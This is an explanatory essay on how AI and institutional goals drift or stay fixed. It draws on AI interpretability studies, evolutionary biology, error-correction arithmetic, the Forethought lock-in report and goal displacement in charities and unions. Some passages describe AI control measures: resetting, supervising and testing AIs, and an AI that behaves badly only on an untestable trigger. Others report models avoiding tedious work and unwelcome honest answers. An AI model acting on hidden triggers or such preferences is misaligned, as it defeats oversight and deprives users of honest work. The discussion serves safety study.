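Some agents may not have a single goal to translate. *Value drift threat models*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which training leaves an AI with a thousand small dispositions, such as seeking power, building tools and caring about people. The AI then builds a more capable successor with somewhat different dispositions, and that successor builds another.

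A successor could lose any of these dispositions. But tools are useful for almost any purpose, so if one AI lost interest in building them, later ones would have reason to start again. The post therefore predicts that power-seeking and tool-building will last. It predicts that care for people will disappear, because each successor would have a different concept of care and nothing outside a sufficiently powerful AI would correct it.

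Dispositions could also be lost because they are inactive when the AI designs its successor. People care about fun, for example, but often leave it out when they write moral philosophy. Dispositions with little influence would be especially vulnerable. If the second-strongest of a thousand dispositions has half the influence of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on, then the top ten have 39 percent of the total influence and the five-hundredth has less than 0.03 percent. Some values may also depend on a particular way of thinking. Someone who loves working slowly through crosswords might lose that pleasure if she could solve any crossword at a glance.

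The post offers no experiments, and its main argument assumes that each AI passes on its values imprecisely. An AI that noticed this might stop building successors until it had solved the problem. The post allows for this, but adds that the AI might instead regard the change in values as moral progress, as people now regard the abolition of slavery. In a comment on the post, Seth Herd expects only an agent's most central goal to have much chance of staying stable, and doesn't think even that is guaranteed.

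### Goals spread through a complex system

In his essay for Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers agents that are even less unified. He thinks advanced AI may resemble an economy or an ecosystem, with many parts pursuing their own aims and no overall goal written down anywhere. If a council has 60 members who want parks and 40 who want roads, it will build parks. If 30 more road-builders join, it will build roads, though no member has changed their mind. The council's goal would be hard to protect because it exists only as a result of who the members are and how they vote.

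Goals are also easier to change in software than in brains. Tomasik attributes some of the stability of human values to brains that are similar to one another and evolve slowly. An engineer can alter a computer's goals or its whole design in an afternoon. He thinks advanced AI could speed up drift without a determined effort to preserve goals. He also doubts that AIs built from messy, trained networks will be able to prove that their improved versions keep the same goals.

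Tomasik thinks goal preservation is especially hard in chaotic systems, where a tiny difference can eventually change everything. But a goal can stay stable even when the details are chaotic. Nobody could predict the path of a single molecule through the air of a heated room, yet a thermostat holds the temperature steady because it compares the actual temperature with a set one. A system whose goal exists only as the result of many interactions has no equivalent of that set temperature.

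Tomasik thinks that drift could stop. He compares a civilisation's values to a golf ball that rolls around a course until it happens to fall into a hole, where it stays unless something knocks it out. But values could drift a long way before that happens. If a civilisation had a 1 percent chance each century of finding a way to fix its values, the average wait would be 10,000 years. The values it finally locked in might seem as alien to people today as modern life would to a medieval peasant. Tomasik leans towards thinking that lasting goal preservation is hard, but says its chances are very unclear.

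### Whether a trained network keeps its goal separate

One reply to these arguments is that a goal would be safe if learning couldn't change it. Economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, suggests that an AI's values might drift less if the parts that encoded them were "small, modular, redundantly stored, and insulated" from changes to the rest of the system. For example, a machine might keep the instruction "make diamonds" in a file that its learning process can't alter.

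The file would prevent motivation drift but not representation drift, because the machine has to use what it has learned to decide what counts as a diamond. The designers could also freeze the machine's concept of a diamond, but then that concept would always treat atoms as indivisible.

Today's neural networks don't come with such a file, so researchers have looked for signs that training produces something like it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a behavioral test that psychologists use to look for such signs in rats. A rat learns the way to some water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that suggests it has a goal it can combine with new information. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit.

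In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of a 32-billion-parameter language model as it wrote code. Each prompt listed a few small jobs, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) whose output identified the next job before the model began to write it. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote code for the same job in C++. The model therefore represented which job to do separately from how to write it in a particular language.

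This separation is only partial. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still do most of the tasks, and its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. The model also seems to keep rereading its task from the prompt instead of storing it. A goal written in the prompt doesn't change as the model learns, but the tendency to follow it depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These were short tasks that a user had just asked for, not final goals.

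Results from other networks are mixed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identifies 11 channels in a network that tracked the location of a piece of cheese in a maze. Changing a single activation could change where the network headed. But the paper describes the network's goals as redundant and distributed, and reports that it pursued different goals in different situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model moving around a grid also encoded where its goal was, but simple changes to its internal activity didn't reliably change its behavior.

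*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then tried to train another program to identify the task from a network's weights. The program failed, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong, because a different program might have succeeded, and sorting data points is not much like pursuing a goal.

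The strongest evidence against a clean separation between learning and what an agent wants comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model a little more on new material. A model that learns to give unsafe advice on one subject may start giving it on others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for any two subjects, the more a model picked up the behavior in one, the more it showed it in the other, at about the same rate across model families and sizes. Changes to the training that limited this spread generally also limited what the model learned. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

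If these models' values were stored in a protected part of the network, training on a narrow task should not change their behavior so broadly. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to produce such a part. But the pattern applies to training that updates the whole network, so it doesn't rule out designing a network that has one.

### Whether the change has a direction

An ontological crisis can make an agent's goal more detailed, as when the diamond machine decides whether carbon-14 counts. This isn't quite erosion, because the agent may lose nothing that its goal contained, and it doesn't push the agent towards any particular goal. But if the machine makes many such decisions without reference to what its designers wanted, its goal may end up far from what they intended.

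The direction in which training shifts a model's answers depends on the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on 11 topics at intervals during training, and recorded whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a small model, Llama-3-3B, on real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on artificial instructions instead barely changed the share of neutral answers and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

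Bhatia and colleagues found that a later stage, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed these positions much less. There were exceptions, such as one training method that raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. The study measured the models' stated opinions, which may not be final goals, but it shows that a model's apparent values can move quickly towards those in its training material.

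Some evidence looks more like convergence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the preferences of language models become more alike as the models get larger. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

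These results fit Taylor's claim that values change with intelligence, but they come from comparing different models, not from following one model as it learns. *Utility Engineering* suggests that the models become alike because they learn from much of the same text. Wang and colleagues say that training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found, but the training text still might. A better test would be to train equally capable models on very different text. The diagonality thesis would look much stronger if their preferences still converged. If each model's preferences instead matched the text it was trained on, the direction of change would come from that text and not from intelligence.

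## Copying errors, repair, and traits that nothing maintains

An agent can lose a goal without deciding to change it or learning anything that casts doubt on it. It has to store the goal somewhere, and stored information picks up errors through copying and as the storage medium decays. Biologists have studied how this happens to traits that organisms no longer use.

Most mammals make their own vitamin C. Humans, apes and monkeys can't, because a gene needed to make it broke in a common ancestor tens of millions of years ago. That ancestor probably got plenty of vitamin C from fruit and leaves, so animals with the broken gene were as healthy as the rest and left as many young. Guinea pigs and many bats lost the same gene independently. The loss did no obvious harm until diets changed, as when sailors spent months at sea and developed scurvy.

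The gene was under relaxed selection, meaning it no longer affected survival or reproduction. Mutations still damage such a gene at the usual rate, but the animals that carry them do as well as any others, so the damage builds up. An unconstrained value, such as the paperclip machine's preference for blue, would erode in the same way.

A useless trait can also disappear because it puts its carriers at a disadvantage. If an organ does nothing but use up food, animals without it will leave more young, so a mutation that removes it will spread. More accurate copying slows erosion by copying errors, but it does much less to preserve a harmful trait, because a single mutation that removes the trait can take over the whole population.

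Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, describes a long dispute about which of these processes made cave animals blind. Darwin suspected that natural selection helped burrowing rodents lose their eyes, because eyes underground are prone to infection. A 2002 study of cave fish found that some of the DNA that affects eye size is also linked to body weight, which suggests that selection for another trait helped shrink the eyes.

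In 2007 Meredith Protas and colleagues tested whether blind Mexican cave fish had lost their eyes and colour through selection or through random damage to their genes. They crossed the cave fish with sighted relatives from the surface and looked for the genes behind the differences. If random damage alone had shrunk the eyes, some of the cave fish's gene variants should have made eyes larger by chance. Every variant they found made eyes smaller, so selection had probably favoured the loss, which suggests that eyes were a disadvantage in the cave. Some of the variants that affected skin colour increased it and others reduced it, as one would expect if selection had stopped maintaining the trait.

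### Bacteria with only one food

A laboratory experiment allows a more direct test. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, and the bacteria divide six or seven times before the next move. The laboratory also freezes samples, so researchers can compare the bacteria with their ancestors.

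Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, recalls a colleague telling him that of course these bacteria had got rid of the functions they didn't use. When Cooper and Lenski tested how the bacteria respired on 95 foods, they found that many populations had lost the same abilities by generation 20,000. Random damage should affect different abilities in different populations, so they concluded that selection for growth on glucose had caused the losses.

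Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a problem with that evidence. The later bacteria scored worse than their ancestors on the respiration test even with glucose, although they had become about 70 percent fitter on it. Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food.

They also compared ordinary bacteria with "mutators", which have a defect in DNA repair that raises their mutation rate about a hundredfold. Six of the 12 populations had become mutators by generation 50,000. In the table, each case is one strain of bacteria on one food:

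| Bacteria | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew slower or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, generation 20,000 | 118 cases | 58 cases |
| Mutators, generation 20,000 | 47 cases | 41 cases |
| Ordinary, generation 50,000 | 80 cases | 52 cases |
| Mutators, generation 50,000 | 39 cases | 115 cases |

After 50,000 generations, the ordinary populations still had more gains than losses, while the mutators had got worse in three-quarters of cases. This points to accumulated damage. If the bacteria had lost these abilities mainly because keeping them reduced fitness, the ordinary populations should have lost them too.

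Leiby and Marx also cooled the bacteria from 37 to 30 degrees. Many mutations make a protein unstable without destroying it, and such proteins tend to hold together better when cooler. The mutators recovered 35 of the 61 abilities they seemed to have lost completely, while the ordinary bacteria recovered 6 of 23. Much of the mutators' apparent loss was therefore only partial damage.

Selection played some part in these losses. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early in the experiment, which is too consistent to be chance. Some of the other abilities were also more useful than they looked. The most widespread early improvement was in growth on acetate, which the bacteria themselves release into the flask. Cooper now thinks both accumulated damage and the side effects of selection shaped what the bacteria can eat.

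Where repair worked, erosion was very slow. Cooper puts the ancestor's mutation rate at about one per thousand cell divisions, so even after 50,000 generations an ordinary line would have picked up only about 50 harmless mutations, spread over more than 4,000 genes.

The repair system was easier to lose than many of the unused abilities. Faulty repair produces more harmful mutations but also more useful ones, and a useful mutation that spreads takes the faulty repair gene with it. An agent that relies on repair to keep its goal would have the same weakness if anything in its environment favoured copies that repaired themselves less.

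### Programs that lost their unused skills

Ostrowski ran a similar experiment on self-copying computer programs in a system called Avida. The programs compete for processor time and make random errors when they copy themselves. They can earn extra time by performing logic operations on numbers. One of these, EQU, compares two strings of zeros and ones and marks where they match.

Ostrowski began with 10 programs that could each perform six to nine different operations, and used each to start 10 populations. She then changed the rules so that only EQU earned extra time. Each population had up to 3,600 programs, and mutations averaged one per ten offspring.

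By the end, only 7 of the 100 populations had lost every operation except EQU. Unlike a biologist studying cave fish, Ostrowski could trace each surviving program's ancestry one mutation at a time and check whether each mutation had helped when it occurred. Across all the populations, 470 mutations led to the lasting loss of an operation. Of these, 167 (36 percent) were beneficial, either because they improved EQU while disabling the other operation or because they saved the time spent on a useless task. Among mutations that didn't cause such a loss, 24 percent were beneficial.

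Ostrowski concluded that selection was an important cause of the losses, since beneficial mutations were overrepresented among them. But the other 303 mutations brought no benefit, so almost two-thirds of the losses happened because nothing maintained the traits. The balance also depended on the mutation rate. When Ostrowski raised it thirtyfold and shortened the experiment to match, the share of losses from beneficial mutations fell from about 41 percent to 30 percent.

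Some unrewarded operations survived because they shared code with EQU. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, looked more closely at two of the original programs whose descendants had always kept an operation called OR. In both, every instruction that OR needed was also necessary for EQU, so a mutation that broke OR also broke EQU. In one population, the most common program ended up performing OR 91 times in its lifetime, although it gained nothing directly from it.

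A value could last in the same way if an agent couldn't lose it without losing a skill it needed. An AI's concern for people might depend partly on its ability to work out what they want, which it would also need for bargaining with them. But that would protect the concern only if it were hard to separate from the ability, and an AI might keep its understanding of people while losing interest in helping them.

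Shared code protects a trait less against active selection than against neglect. Ostrowski and colleagues ran new populations in which programs gained processor time for one operation and lost it for another. Evolution separated most of the pairs they tested, even when the operations shared much of their code. An AI's concern for people might therefore survive long neglect but disappear if it became a handicap.

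### How long a message selection can maintain

Selection can protect only a limited amount of information, even when all of it is useful. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a message can be before copying errors overwhelm it.

Suppose a message has *L* symbols, and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability *u*. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*) multiplied by itself *L* times, which is close to exp(−*uL*). Suppose also that an intact message produces σ copies for every one that a damaged message produces. The intact message can last only if its perfect copies alone keep pace with the copies of damaged messages:

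σ × exp(−*uL*) > 1, which means that *L* < ln(σ) / *u*.

This limit is the error threshold. If an intact message produces ten times as many copies as a damaged one and there is one error per million symbols, the message can be at most about 2.3 million symbols long. A message of 3 million symbols would disappear, because only 5 percent of its copies would be perfect and a tenfold advantage can't make up for that.

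Most copies may be faulty even below the threshold. In the same example, a message of 1 million symbols would last indefinitely, but only about 30 percent of the population would carry an intact copy at any time. At 2 million symbols, the figure would be about 4 percent.

More accurate copying raises the limit much more than a bigger advantage does. If intact messages produced a hundred times as many copies as damaged ones, rather than ten times as many, the limit would only double, to 4.6 million symbols. Making copying ten times as accurate would raise the limit tenfold, to 23 million.

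With an advantage of 1 percent, selection could maintain only about 10,000 symbols. If an intact message has no advantage, σ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so selection can't maintain a message of any length. This applies to an unconstrained value, even if the agent's useful skills are well below the threshold.

Eigen's formula is an approximation that assumes a very large population in which all damaged messages do equally badly and none changes back. It also assumes that errors disappear only because their carriers leave fewer copies, but a digital agent can remove errors in other ways.

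### Repair by majority vote

An agent can store several copies of its goal, compare them regularly and correct any that differ from the majority. This error correction works whether or not the information is useful, so it would restore a preference for blue paperclips as reliably as the instructions for running a power station.

Suppose an agent keeps 15 copies of one yes-or-no fact about its goal. Each copy has a 1 percent chance of flipping to the wrong answer in any year, and the agent resets all of them to the majority answer once a year. The majority will be wrong only if at least eight copies flip in the same year. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight copies out of 15, so the chance is about

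6,435 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 6 in 10¹³.

Over a billion years, that adds up to a risk of about 0.06 percent. A single copy would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through the first century without an error. The risk falls quickly as the number of copies rises:

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority per year | Average wait for a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
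| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 82 million years |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion years |

These figures depend on the yearly repair. If nobody compared the 15 copies for a century, each would have a 63 percent chance of having been wrong at some point. If errors never reversed themselves, there would be about an 86 percent chance that most of the copies were wrong by the end of the century, in which case a vote would overwrite the remaining correct ones.

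As with the five sites earlier, a shared cause of failure would undo most of this protection. If a bad software update or a saboteur had a 1 in a million chance each year of changing most of the copies at once, the average time until most copies were wrong would fall from 1.7 trillion years to about a million.

It would be very hard to show from experience that the shared risk was low enough. Fifty years without a shared failure is still compatible with a risk of several percent a year. An engineer who claims a risk of less than one in a trillion has to rely on an argument about what could go wrong, and the argument may have left something out.

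### A proposal for preserving values for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies error correction to the values of a whole civilisation. It argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The report says little about whether anyone is likely to do so.

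The institution would first need a detailed record of its values. Written texts leave too much out. As Forethought points out, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a moral problem created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could store an entire mind and ask it such questions. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

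Keeping that record intact is mostly a solved problem. For long messages, error-correcting codes need much less storage than keeping 15 copies. In theory, a modest amount of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. Engineers can also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the calculation's length.

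Forethought links to a rough estimate for storing a petabyte, about a million gigabytes, for a billion years. The estimate assumes the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. If the institution stores each bit five times and corrects errors by majority vote every day, the chance of even one uncorrected error in a billion years is about 0.01 percent. To survive accidents such as earthquakes, it would keep the whole archive at five sites and replace a lost site within a day. Even if each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each day, the chance of losing all five on the same day at some point in a billion years would be about 0.04 percent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times as much storage as a single copy.

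An institution that used 96 percent of its storage to back up everything would be at a serious disadvantage against its rivals, but it could limit this level of protection to a few crucial files, such as the minds that interpret its values.

The archive would also need a working civilisation to supply power and replace old hardware. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of a natural disaster permanently ending human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would probably end within a million years. Forethought expects an AI civilisation to be much safer, because an asteroid or supervolcano would threaten it mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, and the AIs could use nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

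People or other AIs might also try to overthrow the institution. Forethought deals with this by assuming that the institution starts with unchallenged economic and military power, which makes it close to a singleton. Its loyal AIs could then outnumber people and disloyal AIs combined, and it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a serious threat. The main exception would be an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when they met.

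### Storing a value and acting on it

The institution's archive would make no difference unless the AIs in charge acted on it, just as a library can keep a perfect copy of a dead religion's scriptures without anybody believing them. Forethought acknowledges that error correction doesn't protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". If learning about the world changes an AI's values, as the previous section discussed, even a perfectly reliable computer will carry out that change.

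The institution could limit such drift by resetting its AIs. If an AI that keeps learning had a 1 percent chance each year of drifting away from its original values, it would almost certainly have drifted after 500 years. If the institution instead restored such AIs to their original state every month, only about 1 in 2,400 would have drifted at any given time, and that share wouldn't grow over the centuries.

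An AI that has just been reset knows nothing about recent events, so it can't do every job. Forethought suggests dividing the work. AIs with long experience would do the jobs that required it, while fresher copies supervised them and blocked anything catastrophic. For difficult decisions, the institution would start up several copies of the original mind, tell them only what they needed to know, and ask for their judgement. The working AIs wouldn't need to understand the institution's values perfectly, as long as they wanted to do what those copies would recommend.

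It is hard to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. Suppose an institution exists to look after people, and its most experienced AI proposes keeping everyone in a pleasant, permanent sleep. The institution could first check whether the proposal plainly contradicts something the founders said. If it doesn't, a fresh copy of the original AI could read a short, accurate summary of the plan, and might be certain that the plan broke a rule that was never meant to be broken. The institution could also give several copies the same arguments in different orders. If the copies that heard the benefits first approved the plan and the others rejected it, the order affected their judgment when it shouldn't have.

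The institution would also test its AIs in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Testing can miss an AI that behaves badly only when it sees something the testers can't produce. For example, it might wait for the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which the testers couldn't find but the AI could quickly check if someone else supplied them. Forethought proposes supervising AIs whenever they receive a kind of input that nobody has been able to test.

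All of this assumes that people can give an AI the values they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Forethought points out that the institution would need to solve only an easier version of that problem. Its AIs would need to be only about as capable as people, and they could be slow and expensive because the institution would have no serious competitors. This is compatible with the common fear that AI developers will fail to control their systems, although some readers saw a tension between the two. The problem might be solvable with enough time, and developers in a hurry could still fail to solve it.

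Forethought is more confident about storing values and defending the institution than about keeping the institution's AIs loyal. It knows of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but says it can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, it thinks it is probably possible for a society to stay stable for a trillion years.

### Mistakes that every copy would make

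Votes and resets work well against random drift. If 1 percent of the AIs that study some new subject come to want something else, a panel of 15 will almost never have a majority that has drifted. But 15 copies of one mind are less independent than 15 computers in different cities. If the subject changes every copy in the same way, the panel will be unanimous and wrong. Resetting the copies wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake when they studied the subject again.

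One critic of the proposal illustrated this with a civilisation that wants to create as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design for happy minds would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that keeps them from seeing the error, so everyone who checks it agrees. The civilisation then fills the universe with something other than happiness, even though its stored goal hasn't changed.

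The civilisation could try to prevent this by making the original design of happy mind its permanent goal. But that design might already be flawed, and the AIs could still accept a bad argument about how to produce more of these minds.

Forethought suggests that an institution could block any line of thought that might cause drift, even if this ended all progress in philosophy. In an extreme case, it could stop technological and social change as well. The critic doubted that anyone could build a filter that recognised every misleading argument, since the people or AIs who designed it might have the same flaw. Technology and philosophy are also hard to separate, because using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions. The reply was that the filter could be extremely crude. Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything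 resembling philosophy, though nobody in the exchange thought this would be a good way to run a civilisation.

A crude filter like that could well keep a civilisation's behaviour stable for a very long time, but the civilisation would have to give up a lot. The same critic argued that how much a civilisation loses by locking in its values matters more than whether it can lock them in. If the only reliable method throws away 99 percent of what it could achieve, a civilisation that cares about its goal might reasonably accept some risk of drift instead, much as the profit-maximising firm accepted some risk of bankruptcy.

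Careful thought might also lead very different institutions to the same values. Forethought says that if so, only institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy could keep the values they started with. The others would change their values for reasons they accepted at the time, and safeguards against drift would have to distinguish such changes from mistakes.

### Breaking a lock-in on purpose

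Formation Research, a group that studies the dangers of permanently fixed values, accepts that digital systems could preserve values almost perfectly. It considers this a threat, because a dictator's values would last as well as anyone else's. Each new leader of North Korea has differed from the last in personality, health and ability, whereas a digital ruler would not need a successor.

Formation Research therefore looks for ways to make such a system less stable, such as building in regular restarts so that the system has to give up control and others get a chance to intervene. Forethought recommends resets for the opposite purpose, to make a system more stable. A restart protects the system's values if the system returns to an exact copy of its original state and keeps its power. It may end the lock-in if the system has to learn its values again or loses control while it is off. Formation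 Research admits that built-in restarts would fail if the system could redesign itself.

Another of its ideas is to add random noise to the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. This would probably make the system worse at everything, including any useful work. The noise would also have to get past the system's error correction. Noise in a few copies would disappear at the next vote, so the saboteurs would have to damage a majority of the copies before then.

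## What happens to the purposes of long-lived organisations

People have run charities, unions and religious orders for much longer than a century. Many of these organisations wrote down their purposes, so we can compare those purposes with what the organisations did later. We have no such record for AIs, which have not yet run an institution for a century.

Goal displacement happens when an organisation starts to pursue something other than the goal it was set up to serve. Usually the new goal was once a means to the old one. In the best-known version, the organisation's survival starts as an instrumental goal that lets it do its work, then becomes a final goal, and people look for work to keep the organisation going.

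The sociologist Robert Michels described how this can happen in a 1911 book based partly on his years in the German Social Democratic Party. According to *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of that book, members of early workers' organisations closely controlled their officials. In Italy, a farm workers' representative couldn't negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. Some English unions chose their delegates by lot. But as the organisations grew, officials needed to know the law, write letters and speak well in public, so full-time professionals took over, and members could no longer follow what their officials were doing.

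These professionals also had more to lose than the members. Tolbert and Hiatt explain in *On Organizations and Oligarchies* that Michels thought officials who lived on their salaries would avoid anything that might get the organisation banned. Suppose a strike would probably win higher wages but has a 10 percent chance of destroying the union. The members might accept that risk, but an official who would have to go back to the factory might not.

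Michels argues more convincingly that leaders escape their members' control than that they then abandon the members' goals. Leaders whom nobody controls may still share those goals, and leaders who don't may want something other than the organisation's survival.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described a kind of goal displacement that doesn't require anyone to be selfish. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he argues that a large organisation needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it teaches them to feel strongly about the rules. They then follow a rule even where it defeats its purpose. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica, on an American expedition, had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the rules required.

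Later researchers looked for organisations that had escaped Michels's "iron law" of rule by a few. The most famous is an American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied after the Second World War. It had two rival parties, its officials earned little more than its members, and members could force a vote on any issue. Printers also worked odd hours and tended to socialise together, so they often talked about union politics. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can tell from one union which of these conditions mattered most. Research on worker-owned cooperatives also found that small pay differences helped, as did rotating jobs so that nobody became the only person who knew how things worked.

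### The foundation that ran out of polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against polio. It raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts, through its March of Dimes campaign. Its head, Basil O'Connor, foresaw the end of its mission as soon as Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine in 1951. He told a colleague, Melvin Glasser, that he felt like the head of General Motors about to hear that his car was obsolete, and hired Glasser to plan for what came next.

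*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how Glasser searched for a new cause. In 1954 he had pollsters ask 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation and which other health problems they cared about. He then drew up 28 criteria. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every class in every region, because that would suit a charity that relied on small gifts. Old age was ruled out partly because O'Connor thought it wouldn't interest the local branches, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little to do.

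The polio vaccine succeeded in April 1955. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would also work on arthritis, birth defects and other diseases, as a "flexible force" for health. The broader mission was unpopular with the public. Donations had reached more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years. By 1959 the branches in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he stopped in 1960, and many volunteers left. Donations rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had dropped arthritis to concentrate on birth defects. It survives today as the March of Dimes.

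Sociologists often cite David Sills's *The Volunteers* on this case, but it came out in 1957, a year before the announcement, so it can't have recorded how the change turned out. Sills wrote mainly about the foundation's local branches and their members, according to a review in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*. The two research groups that Glasser hired to help plan the foundation's future also supported Sills's study.

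Whether this was goal displacement depends on what the goal was. If the goal was to defeat polio, the leaders kept the organisation and replaced its purpose. Several of Glasser's criteria were about what would keep the organisation running. But O'Connor said it would be wrong to break up an organisation with so much skill and public support when it could do more good. If his final goal was better health, polio was only the first job, and keeping the foundation going was a sensible way to do the next one.

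One way to tell these apart is to look for cases where what helped the cause did not help the organisation. In 1964 O'Connor gave up the arthritis programme so that a single charity could lead that work, which someone who cared only about the foundation's size would have been reluctant to do. But polio was still spreading outside the United States, and decades later National Geographic reported that it persisted in a few countries despite an international eradication campaign. A foundation that cared only about polio could have moved its efforts abroad. The foundation's leaders seem to have wanted several things, including better health for children and a future for the organisation they had built.

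### Organisations that closed, and one that hasn't changed much

The American Anti-Slavery Society faced a similar choice and eventually closed. One of its founders, William Lloyd Garrison, proposed closing it in 1865, when slavery was almost abolished. Most members disagreed because freed slaves still had no right to vote, and Garrison left. The society disbanded in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited states from denying people the vote because of their race. Its members saw their task more broadly than Garrison did, but they stopped when they thought they had finished it, even though the society could have taken up many other injustices that black Americans still faced.

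A founder can also plan for a foundation to close. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, designed his to shut down after his death, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* recounts. It closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died. This prevents a foundation from outliving its purpose, but the founder has to guess how long the work will take.

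The Hospital of St Cross in Winchester, England, is at the other extreme. Bishop Henry of Blois founded it in the 1130s to house thirteen poor men and feed a hundred others each day. It still houses elderly men and gives bread and beer to travellers who ask. But it has not always served its original purpose. In the first half of the nineteenth century its master, a clergyman and earl, kept much of the income for himself until a court intervened in 1853.

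These cases show that several outcomes are possible, but not how common each one is. Suppose 100 campaigns achieve their aims, 80 of them close, and 20 adopt new causes. Fifty years later, someone who studies only the surviving campaigns will find that all of them changed their purpose, and may conclude that successful campaigns nearly always do so, when only 20 percent did.

Very old organisations can make purposes seem more durable than they are. If 1,000 medieval almshouses opened and only 10 remain, all still looking after the poor, a visitor might think that almshouses are extraordinarily good at keeping their purpose. But the other 990 may have run out of money, or their trustees may have spent it on something else. Survival can also depend on whether people still want what an organisation provides. Kongo Gumi, the centuries-old Japanese firm, built temples for most of its history,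 and its customers went on wanting temples. A firm just as devoted to making chain mail would have lost most of its customers and probably closed, so people looking at old firms today would not see it.

### New people

A foundation can't grow, or even stay the same size, without hiring people. Those people strongly influence what it does, so its values tend to move towards those of the people it can hire, even if nobody is disloyal.

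Suppose a foundation's staff start out much more committed to its cause than the average job applicant. A tenth of them leave each year, and the managers choose replacements carefully, but the new staff have on average only 80 percent of the extra commitment of the existing staff. Because each generation of staff measures recruits against itself, the foundation's extra commitment erodes by 2 percent a year. Half of it is gone after about 34 years, and only about 13 percent remains after a century.

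The result changes if the managers can measure recruits against the founders instead. If every new group has 80 percent of the founders' extra commitment, the average falls to that level and stays there. This is hard to do with people because the founders are dead and the current staff have to interpret whatever they left behind.

An agent that can copy itself avoids the problem, because each new worker can start with all of the original's commitment and its workers never retire. Forethought lists human delegates among the causes of instability in past institutions, because people also want survival, status and sex. Michels's explanation wouldn't apply either, since a group of copies that all want the same thing would have no officials with salaries to protect. But an agent might find it cheaper to employ AIs that other developers had trained. It would then be hiring from a pool again, and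 its work would come to reflect what those AIs were like.

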